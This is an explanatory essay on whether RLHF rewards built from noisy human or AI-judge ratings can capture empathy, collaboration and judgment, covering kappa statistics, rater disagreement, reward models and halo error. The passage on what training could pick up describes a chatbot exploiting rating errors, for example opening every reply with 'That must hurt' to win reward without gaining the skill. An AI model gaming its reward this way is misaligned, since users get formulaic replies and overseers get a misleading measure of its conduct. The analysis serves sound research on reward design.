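# Can reward signals capture social skills that human raters judge unreliably?

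## What is being rated, and how does a rating become a reward?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and then go through further training that shapes how they answer people. In much of that further training, the model writes a response, the response receives a numerical score called a reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. A computer can check the answer to a sum or a piece of code, but no such check exists for a reply to someone in distress, so the reward comes from people's ratings or from a second AI system that stands in for the raters. A century of research in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, shows that such ratings are noisy and that raters often err in the same direction. Whether a reward built on them can teach a model to be empathetic, collaborative or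 sound in judgment therefore depends as much on how well the ratings measure those qualities as on the machine learning.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has just lost a promotion to a colleague she trained. The chatbot might reply, "That must hurt, especially when you taught him the job. How are you doing tonight?" Or it might reply, "I'm sorry, that's hard to take. Ask your manager this week what decided it, while it's fresh. I can help you plan what to say." Careful raters could disagree about which is better. The first, a listening reply, names her feeling and invites her to say more, but someone who has read many chatbot replies may find it formulaic. The second, a planning reply, moves almost at once to advice she didn't ask for, which some people in her place would welcome and others would resent. The woman is the recipient, the person the reply is meant to help, while the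 raters are usually strangers who read the exchange afterwards.

### Three skills, described as conduct

Empathy can mean a feeling, a trait or a way of talking, and only the last is visible in a transcript. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) therefore define empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to a person's emotions, experiences and perspectives to make that person feel understood. One of the questionnaires they study covers how far a supporter validates the other person's emotions, encourages them to say more, and shows understanding by paraphrasing. It also covers three faults: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing emotions.

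People's conduct does not always seem to match their feelings. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants comforted an AI that played someone in trouble. Their self-reported empathy explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in how empathically they wrote, as scored by an AI system. Self-report is a weak gauge of feeling, so this does not make feeling irrelevant, but it does mean that a rating of the words does not also measure the feeling behind them.

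PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-old students, has a worked-out definition of collaborative problem solving, which it tested in 2015. *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving* (Graesser, Kuo and Liao, 2017) describes the skill as an individual's capacity to solve a problem with others by sharing understanding and effort and pooling knowledge. Its observable parts are establishing a shared understanding, taking appropriate action, and keeping the team organised. Students were tested on these in chats with computer-controlled teammates. Under the OECD's *CPS Xandar scoring guide*, a student gets credit for suggesting that the team divide the questions among its members. On another item, a line that "sounds collaborative" but brings the team no closer to an approach gets no credit. By that standard, the planning reply's offer of help is only a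 beginning, because a good collaborator would first find out what the woman wants from the talk with her manager.

Judgment is the hardest of the three to tie to particular words. In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026), it concerns which available actions are defensible in the circumstances, and the paper warns that a user's agreement is poor evidence of it. If the woman added that she will resign by email tonight, a reply that cheers her on might please her more than any other and still be bad judgment. Psychologists' accounts of wise reasoning, tabulated in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), include knowing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking out other people's viewpoints, and allowing for change. None of these has a fixed wording. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its model should behave, Anthropic prefers judgment to strict rules because judgment adapts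 to new situations, but concedes that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". The loss of evaluability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn judgment into a number.

People can exercise all three skills without being able to explain how. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) makes this point about knowledge in general. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how it is done, and we recognise moods in a face while identifying the signs only vaguely. Similarly, a rater may be right to prefer the listening reply without having a good explanation for it. Polanyi thought that studying a skilled performance can reveal some of its elements, but that the learner still has to discover the knack of combining them. The questionnaire items on validating and paraphrasing are elements of this sort, and Kumar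 and colleagues note that the same phrasing can be validating in one context and patronising in another. A tacit social skill, then, is an interpersonal ability that people can show and partly recognise but cannot fully state as rules.

### Agreement and truth

Reliability is how much ratings of the same thing agree when the rater or the occasion changes. Validity is how well a rating reflects the skill it is meant to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Similarly, if every rater preferred the longer reply, they would all choose the planning reply and agree completely, but their ratings would measure length.

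Validity also depends on how a score is used. APA's *Validity*, a chapter of the American standards for psychological and educational testing, calls for validating the interpretation of a score for a particular purpose, not the test itself. Ratings by strangers may be good evidence of which reply strangers admire, but it takes a separate argument to use them as evidence of which reply helped the woman, and another to use them as a training target.

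Reliability is easier to compute. In a hypothetical example, two raters score 20 replies from 1 (not at all) to 3 (fully) on how well each reply validates the recipient's feelings.

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 1** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| **A gives 2** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| **A gives 3** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The raters gave the same score to 13 of the 20 replies, or 65 percent. Two people assigning scores at random, in the same proportions as these raters, would agree by chance 34 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa divides the raters' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.65 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.47.

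Plain kappa counts a near miss as a complete failure. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, on a scale for observing how hospital staff treat inpatients, explains why that is too harsh: two observers who choose neighbouring positive categories differ much less than two who choose a positive and a negative one. Weighted kappa therefore charges more for larger gaps. In the form that *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* sets out, it is

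$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{weighted disagreement observed}}{\text{weighted disagreement expected by chance}}$$

With the common quadratic weights on a three-point scale, a one-step gap counts as 1/4 and a two-step gap counts as 1. The table has six one-step gaps and one two-step gap, so the observed disagreement is 6 × 1/4 + 1 = 2.5. Chance would produce 9.6 one-step gaps and 3.6 two-step gaps, which total 2.4 + 3.6 = 6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 2.5/6, or 0.58. If B had given a 3 to the reply with the two-step gap, kappa would be 0.75, so a single rating can change the result substantially in a small sample. Kumar and colleagues also found a median of 0.58 between pairs of experts across 21 questions about empathic communication.

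A related statistic, the intraclass correlation, gives the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. Quadratic weighted kappa is an estimate of it. A constant gap between raters lowers the "absolute agreement" version of the intraclass correlation but not the "consistency" version. If one rater gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, consistency is perfect but absolute agreement is only 0.67. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends comparing the two, because a higher consistency figure indicates a systematic difference between raters. Neither version detects an error that all the raters share.

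### Why raters disagree

Random error is the most familiar reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the identical response more than once on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by 15 points or more. One person gave the same stock chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters who had no real opinion to report. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed salient, as when someone scored the same neutral answer about a celebrity 87 and later 54. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency and sorted them by their own reading, so the proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general. But the second pattern is what one would expect in the promotion example. A rater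 thinking about the woman's hurt will favour the listening reply, and the same rater thinking about her career may favour the other.

Systematic error shifts ratings in a particular direction. Raters disagree when their systematic errors differ, as when one is consistently more severe than another. But when most raters share the same error, it makes them agree, so no reliability statistic can detect it. This makes shared rater bias especially troublesome. What looks like noise can also contain bias. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, so including the less consistent raters in the average lowers the harm score.

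Some raters disagree because they want different things. After losing a promotion, some people want company and others want a plan. A rater who imagines being in the woman's place may accurately report either wish, so this disagreement should not be treated as error. Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater may answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem, but a better question would fix it.

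These sources of disagreement call for different remedies, but they usually can't be told apart in the data that developers publish. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares crowdworkers with experts, had to exclude two well-known datasets. One assigned a single participant to each conversation, and the other contained only aggregated scores with no record of who gave them.

### From ratings to reward

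The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by showing a rater a prompt and two responses, and the rater picks the one they judge better. These comparisons are simple to collect, and they cancel out a rater's overall severity, which affects both responses alike. But raters still make these judgments under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident but wrong answer.

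The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores. It supposes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden quality *r*, and that the chance of a rater's preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

With no gap, either response is equally likely to be chosen. The better response is chosen about 73 percent of the time with a gap of 1, and about 88 percent with a gap of 2. Choices about empathy follow this general pattern. When Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people which of two conversations was more empathic, they chose the one with the higher AI-assigned score 51 percent of the time when the scores were one point apart, 73 percent at five points and 93 percent at ten.

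Now suppose 73 raters in 100 prefer the listening reply. The formula gives it a lead of 1, whether all 100 raters share a mild, wavering preference or 73 firmly want comfort and 27 firmly want a plan. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that pairwise choices from a mixed population are not enough to recover the mixture, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. So by this step, the distinction between noise and real differences in what people want, already hard to draw from the ratings, is largely lost.

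Next comes the reward model, a model trained on these judgments to give any response a score. It is typically a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the reward model scores the listening reply 0.2 and the planning reply 0.7, it gives the rater's actual choice, the listening reply, a 38 percent probability, and training pushes the first score up and the second down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the raters were using, on the examples they saw. If every rejected reply in the data were rude, the reward model could fit the data by detecting rudeness, without learning anything about the finer choice between listening and planning.

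Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The raters are no longer involved at this stage, and no person reads most of the responses that the reward model scores.

There are two common variants. In one, developers replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model prompted to rate responses, and use its ratings either to train a reward model or directly as the reward. In the other, called a rubric reward, they write a list of criteria, have an AI judge score each one, and add up the scores. Kumar and colleagues used a score of this form to evaluate people, though not to train a model. They added the ratings for three good behaviours and subtracted the ratings for three faults, each on a five-point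 scale. The listening reply might get 4, 4 and 3 for validation, elaboration and understanding, and the minimum of 1 for each fault, for a total of 8. The planning reply might get 3, 1 and 2, with a 4 for unsolicited advice and 1 for each of the other faults, for a total of 0. Whoever wrote the rubric has settled the raters' disagreement in advance. If the woman wanted a plan, the reward will be consistently wrong for her and for everyone like her.

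### What training could pick up

It helps to write a single rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{skill} + \text{shared bias} + \text{the rater's own leanings} + \text{random error}$$

Random error is the least worrying term because it averages out over enough comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), training on 300,000 comparisons followed much the same trend, though somewhat less tightly, after random noise reversed a third of the labels. Raters' individual leanings blend into the group's average taste, but any bias they share remains. *ABC-Align* (2026) isolates shared bias in a simulation where a "teacher" labels pairs without noise, but according to a tilted version of the true reward. The labels are consistent with each other, and training on more of them only reproduces the tilt more exactly.

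A reward model fitted to ratings therefore learns some mixture of the skill and the shared bias, and how well it fits the ratings doesn't show how much of each it has learned. Reinforcement learning then raises the total reward in whichever way is easier. A chatbot could get a higher reward by getting better at telling when the woman wants to talk and when she wants a plan, or by opening every reply with "That must hurt", if raters like the phrase. The second way is exploitation, which means raising the reward through errors in the ratings rather than through the skill they stand for. How much of the learned reward tracks the skill, and does the skill still improve once training optimizes strongly for the reward?

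## How far do raters agree about empathy, collaboration and judgment?

Raters agree well about some parts of a supportive conversation and poorly about others, so a single agreement figure for empathy is of little use to anyone who plans to train on the ratings. The most detailed evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who compared experts, AI judges and crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) in a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Fewer studies cover collaboration and judgment, and their measures of agreement are harder to compare.

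### Empathy

Kumar and colleagues took 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help, 50 from each of four collections. Each collection has its own questionnaire, with 21 questions across the four. EPITOME, which covers exchanges on mental-health forums, has three questions on a three-point scale. Perceived Empathy has nine on a seven-point scale, most of them about how the reply would make the recipient feel. Empathetic Dialogues has three, and Lend an Ear has six, on the three good behaviours and three faults described earlier. Three of the paper's authors (two senior professors of communication and a junior colleague) answered the matching questionnaire for each conversation. Crowdworkers and three AI systems answered the same questions.

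Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The table shows nine of the questions. Its first column of figures gives the middle value of the three expert pairs. The other two columns compare the median expert rating with the crowd's average and with an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Question about the reply | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | AI judge with experts |
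|---|---|---|---|
| How much practical advice or help does it offer? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Does it ask questions and encourage elaboration? | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Does it give unsolicited advice? | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
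| Does it show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Does it validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The experts agreed most about acts visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding, which a rater has to infer. The lowest figure, 0.11, was for two experts' ratings of how fluent the replies were, not for empathy. Most of the replies were probably fluent enough, and when the things rated hardly differ, even small disagreements lower kappa.

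The 0.60 for making someone feel understood seems to break the pattern, since nobody can see in a transcript whether someone felt understood. The experts may have agreed about one general impression of the reply and reported it several times. Their answers to eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions were close to redundant, and anyone who knew an expert's other scores for a reply could nearly predict the score for feeling understood.

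Better-prepared experts might agree more. These three received only a brief overview of each questionnaire, whereas communication researchers usually train coders together until they agree. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained coders, using a different coding scheme, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, an agreement measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters.

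The AI judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a median agreement of 0.60. It was helped by being compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating, and by a prompt that included a guide to empathic listening and three examples scored by experts. But it did badly on an important question, whether a reply dismisses the person's emotions. Agreement on that question was 0.49 among the experts and only 0.17 between the judge and the experts. The other two systems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better. All three date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may have improved.

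Crowdworkers did much worse, with a median agreement with the experts of 0.33. (The preprint's discussion section gives 0.20, but its question-by-question results have a median of 0.33.) They also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive, because it treats the person's trouble as everybody's. One crowdworker agreed, but another took the line as validating, a third as encouraging elaboration and a fourth as demonstrating understanding. In 48 percent of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers give credit for good intentions. Neither averaging several crowdworkers' ratings nor training them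 for up to an hour closed the gap.

Experts can also agree far less than those in Kumar's study did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They had first spent 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their differences, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.30 for active listening and 0.20 for empathy and validation.

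Strictness explains part of this. The most lenient psychiatrist's empathy scores averaged 1.24 points above the strictest one's on a five-point scale, which lowers absolute agreement. The kind of replies being rated probably matters too. People wrote the replies in Kumar's study, and for three of the four collections the researchers deliberately included some that the crowd had scored high and some it had scored low. Jafari's replies all came from four recent chatbots, which seldom write as clumsily as strangers on a forum, so the psychiatrists had finer differences to judge. Training is closer to Jafari's study, because a rater often compares two replies from the same model. If the kind of reply does matter, the 0.58 overstates the agreement to expect in the ratings that go into a reward.

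Averaging over raters helps with noise. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* such raters has reliability

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

When a single rater's reliability (*r*) is 0.20, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.43, and it takes 16 raters to reach 0.8. When *r* is 0.58, three raters are enough to reach 0.8. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports low single-rater reliability among experts who rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four of the five scales, including empathy, a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26, while the reliability of the panel's averages was between 0.79 and 0.84. Only eight to ten experts rated each session, so the averages for individual sessions were somewhat less reliable. A second panel of similar experts would therefore give similar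 averages, but it might still be wrong about how the replies felt to the people who received them.

### The recipient's own rating

In the Perceived Empathy collection, recipients rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen and cared for a reply made them feel. Experts and crowdworkers had to guess these ratings from the text. The crowdworkers came closer, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11 for the experts. At face value, this counts against treating expert ratings as the standard, since recipients should know better than communication experts how a reply made them feel.

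Another explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that people who have just received a kind message may feel obliged to rate it kindly, and crowdworkers may feel a similar pressure. The recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 and 7, and the crowdworkers also scored generously. Two generous groups can look alike on kappa without agreeing about which replies were better.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a recipient would score three replies 5, 6 and 7. A strict expert scores them 3, 4 and 5, which keeps the same order but is two points lower throughout. A crowdworker scores them 6, 5 and 7, which reverses the first two. Weighted kappa with the recipient is 0.25 for the expert and 0.50 for the crowdworker. Yet the expert's ratings would be better for training a reward model, because it learns from which reply a rater prefers. A rank correlation, which ignores the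 level of the scores, would distinguish between the two explanations better than kappa does. Until someone settles this, the finding does not show that crowdworkers understand recipients better than experts do.

Some developers still have to choose which raters to use. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) describes a dataset built on the judgments of two trained lay annotators. The paper's reasons are that patients are lay people too and that clinicians focused on the diagnosis often miss openings for empathy. This is a reasonable argument for choosing lay raters over clinicians, but a kappa of 0.33 is still low and only weakly supports treating lay raters as substitutes for the patient.

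Studies of doctors and patients find a similar gap. Röttele, Schlett and colleagues (2021), in *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication*, asked 32 German general practitioners and 252 of their patients with back pain to rate the doctors' communication. The questionnaires covered shared decision-making, open and effective communication, and satisfaction. The researchers then divided the variation in the scores by source:

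| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between doctors in overall communication | 1.0% |
| Differences between the three aspects of communication | 3.7% |
| Doctors and patients differing about particular doctors | 16.3% |
| Doctors and patients differing about particular aspects | 32.7% |
| Unexplained, including random error | 46.2% |

Doctors gave higher scores than their patients for shared decision-making, while patients gave higher scores for openness and satisfaction. The scores depended far more on who was rating and what they were rating than on the doctor. Patients of the same doctor agreed with each other barely more than with patients of other doctors.

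Doctors may still differ in how well they communicate despite the 1 percent figure, because each patient had seen only their own consultation, and a doctor may well talk differently to different people. The doctors were rating themselves and gave one overall rating to cover all their patients. Neutral observers do only somewhat better. Röttele and colleagues cite two studies in which observers rated health-care students, and the students' communication skill explained 3 percent of the variation in one and 11 percent in the other.

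Outsiders have trouble even with the simpler task of naming what someone feels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, annotators' labels for the customers' emotions agreed with the customers' own reports at a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.21. Asking raters to imagine themselves as the recipient does not obviously help. *EMPA* (2026), which presents a test of empathy in chatbots, describes a pilot that asked annotators to do this with characters such as elite climbers and people with rare diseases. The annotators could not imagine lives so unlike their own and relied on stereotypes. The paper does not treat their ratings as ground truth for small differences between replies.

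Recipients of empathy can also misjudge it, although having them do the rating would be simplest. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared chatbots that coached people to exercise, one of them deliberately unempathic. Some participants rated that one the most empathic. The paper still concludes that people benefited from empathy they had trouble noticing, based on correlations between an AI system's empathy scores for the conversations and participants' self-reports, such as whether they intended to follow the advice. Those correlations are modest evidence of benefit. The evidence that participants had trouble noticing empathy is stronger, because the researchers knew which chatbot they had designed to be unempathic.

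### Collaboration

PISA avoided disagreement between raters by giving students scripted teammates and fixed choices. Google's Vantage system tests the skill in open conversation, so someone has to rate it. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 188 Americans aged 18 to 25. Each did two half-hour group tasks with three AI teammates, which produced 373 usable conversations. In most of them, a single language model played all the teammates and steered the conversation towards situations that would test the participant, for instance by having one teammate start and prolong an argument.

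Two education specialists from New York University rated how participants resolved conflicts and managed the project. They scored each turn that gave any evidence of either skill from 1 to 4, then gave the whole conversation an overall score unless there was too little evidence. Both specialists rated about a quarter of the conversations. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement on whole conversations was between 0.45 and 0.64, covering both whether to give a score and what the score should be.

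So the experts agreed about collaboration roughly as well as Kumar's experts agreed about empathy, but they needed more preparation to do so. The system's AI evaluator agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But the researchers had fitted the last step of its scoring to human ratings, so it could have learned these two raters' habits.

Two raters are a small sample, but 0.45 to 0.64 is about what one would expect from workplace ratings. In a 1996 meta-analysis of job-performance ratings, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt put the reliability of one supervisor's rating of overall performance at about 0.52. Supervisors see far more of an employee than these two raters saw in half an hour of chat, but they don't seem to agree with one another much more.

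When a group gets on well, its members have no conflict to resolve, so even careful raters have nothing to rate. The staged arguments deal with this problem. The same problem arose in *Does the inclusion of 'professional development' teaching improve medical students' communication skills?* (Joekes, Noble and colleagues, 2011), where tutors rated students' interviews with simulated patients. Agreement was only 0.17 on how well students picked up leads and 0.16 on whether they responded to psychosocial concerns. The tutors explained that some of the patients had offered no particular leads or concerns. Ordinary chatbot conversations are poor evidence of collaboration for the same reason, since many users simply ask for something and get it.

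### Judgment

Most of the evidence on judgment comes from medicine. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI models handle health conversations, physicians only mark whether a reply meets a written criterion. Many of the criteria concern judgment, such as when to ask for more information, when to send someone to emergency care and how firmly to state a conclusion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

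The physicians agreed in 77.5 percent of cases, but they marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65 percent of cases. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is well below the typical figure for Kumar's experts on empathy, even though the physicians had only two options to choose from.

Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the marks. Missing information mattered more. A separate group process had already labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know. They disagreed about equally often when nothing was uncertain (13.2 percent) and when the prompt was complete but the medicine itself was unsettled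 (13.4 percent). Consistent with this, the most disputed group of criteria concerned whether the reply should have sought more context, with disagreement in 30 percent of cases.

However, the labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is specific to individual combinations of reply, criterion and physician. No physician marked the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of that remainder is steady difference of opinion and how much is chance. Still, the pattern fits the promotion example, where raters have to guess whether the woman wants comfort or a plan.

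OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a similar level of raw agreement on a harder subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of replies the clinicians approved. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they approved half, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they approved 80 percent.

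Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists afterwards, and the interviews help explain such numbers. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on this, and reserved high marks for the few that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. They disagreed because they were applying different rules, not because either was careless, and a developer who picked one of these rules and wrote it down could probably get much better agreement.

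The psychiatrists' disagreement about danger is harder to resolve. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. These concerns conflicted in replies to people with suicidal thoughts, where the psychiatrists' scores diverged more than they did on replies about ADHD. The difference was real but small, about 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale, and replies about hallucinations divided them just as much. With only three raters, the study shows that qualified psychiatrists can disagree on principle, but not how often they do.

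Other clinicians have agreed much better on a closely related task. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who rated simulated conversations for safety. These clinicians had gone through calibration, and according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) they filled in a form with 30 specific items, each with a definition. In an earlier trial described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians with little training used an older version of the rubric and gave matching ratings only 36 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the question. The later result shows that experts can agree about safety. Comparing the two trials doesn't show what made the difference, because the figures are on different scales and the rubric, the training and the conversations all changed.

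### Which aspects can raters judge reliably?

The simplest reading of all this is that raters agree about what they can see and disagree about what they have to infer. Joekes and colleagues provide a good test of it, because their tutors used a scale that spelled out the behaviour required for every score. Two tutors rated each of 53 interviews, and their weighted kappas included:

| Aspect of the interview | Weighted kappa |
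|---|---|
| Beginning of the interview | 0.54 |
| Eye contact | 0.47 |
| Encouraging the patient to continue | 0.42 |
| Empathy | 0.25 |
| Use of silence | 0.23 |
| Warmth | 0.22 |
| Body posture | 0.21 |

The top and middle of the table fit the simple reading, but silence and posture do not. Anyone can notice a silence, but the tutors had to decide whether the student had used it well, which depends on what the patient was about to say. Kumar's study has a similar example. Experts and a crowdworker all noticed that a supporter had asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The crowdworker gave the question full marks for exploring the person's feelings, while the experts gave it half marks because it pushed the work back onto the person who had asked for support.

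Raters are therefore most reliable about whether a recognisable act took place, such as asking a question, giving advice or turning the conversation towards oneself. Trained experts can also reach fair agreement on how someone handled a conflict or a shared task, if the conversation contained one. With a detailed form, they can agree closely about specified dangers. Raters are least reliable about whether an act suited the recipient, whose verdict often differs from theirs. For the woman who lost the promotion, most raters would agree that the listening reply contains a question and the planning reply contains advice. They would agree much less about which reply she needed, and judging that is the hardest part of the skill to put into a written criterion.

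## What systematic errors do human raters make?

Psychologists have studied raters' errors for more than a century, mostly in ratings of soldiers, employees and students. Many of these errors are systematic, and some would harm a reward more than others. When training uses comparisons, a rater who scores every reply low does little damage, but one who credits a warm reply with sound advice it doesn't contain does more, because that error favours one reply over the other.

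### Halo

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined officers' ratings of their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more strongly than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, explains that a judge who likes someone tends to rate him high on every favourable ability, so even ratings of unrelated abilities correlate highly. Thorndike called this error halo. Saal (1980) describes it as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior and to let that opinion influence the score for each quality.

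*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three ways a halo effect can arise. A rater may like a reply overall and score it higher on every criterion. One striking feature, such as the opening "That must hurt", may dominate the rater's view of the rest. Or the rater may not distinguish between two criteria, such as validating someone's feelings and showing an understanding of them. In each case, six scores may contain little more information than one.

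But good qualities often go together. People who listen well probably both ask more questions and show more understanding, so an accurate rater would score them high on both. In 1981 the psychologist William Cooper distinguished this "true halo" from "illusory halo", which the rater introduces. Kumar's communication experts gave nearly redundant answers to eight of the nine questions about perceived empathy, and either kind of halo could explain the redundancy.

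A high correlation between sub-scores cannot settle the matter. Suppose that a rater's score on each of two criteria is the reply's real standing on that criterion plus the rater's general liking for the reply. Let the real standings each have a variance of 1 and correlate at *ρ*, and let the liking have a variance of *h* and be unrelated to either. The scores then correlate at

$$r = \frac{\rho + h}{1 + h}$$

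If the qualities really correlate at 0.6 and the rater has no halo, *r* is 0.6. If they correlate at only 0.2 and *h* is 1, *r* is (0.2 + 1) / (1 + 1), which is also 0.6. Someone who has only the scores can't use *r* to tell these two cases apart.

Real differences between performances may have little effect on how strongly ratings correlate. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in how closely the qualities really went together. Only extreme differences between the sets reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. Kevin Murphy and colleagues later called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, in a 1993 review titled *Nature and consequences of halo error*. They did so partly because nobody had separated true from illusory halo and the consequences of halo were often unclear.

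Showing that one judgment changes another requires an experiment. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 American students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian instructor. About half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and the rest saw one in which he was cold and distrustful. The first group liked him more, rating him 5.5 against 3.2 on an eight-point scale. Most of the first group also found his looks appealing, while most of the second group found the same looks irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, and nearly everyone in the second group disliked it. To check that he hadn't just smiled more in one version, the researchers showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both.

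The students didn't know that this had happened, and most told the researchers that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If raters are this unaware of halo, telling them to avoid it may not help much. However, whether an accent is appealing is a matter of taste, so the experiment doesn't show that halo also distorts judgments that have a right answer.

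One remedy is to give each criterion to a different rater, so that a rater's impression of one quality can't affect their score for another. Eckes and Jin cite evidence that this reduces such spillover, known as illusory halo, but it costs more and doesn't help if the same striking feature sways every rater. They tried a statistical alternative on examiners who marked essays by learners of German. The method flags examiners who treat all the criteria as equally hard when their colleagues do not. In one of two studies, it flagged three of the 12 examiners as possible cases of illusory halo, but it fitted the scores no better than a simpler model without halo. It also depends on some examiners being free of the error, because if none of them distinguished between the criteria, the criteria would look equally hard.

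### Severity, central tendency and the individual rater

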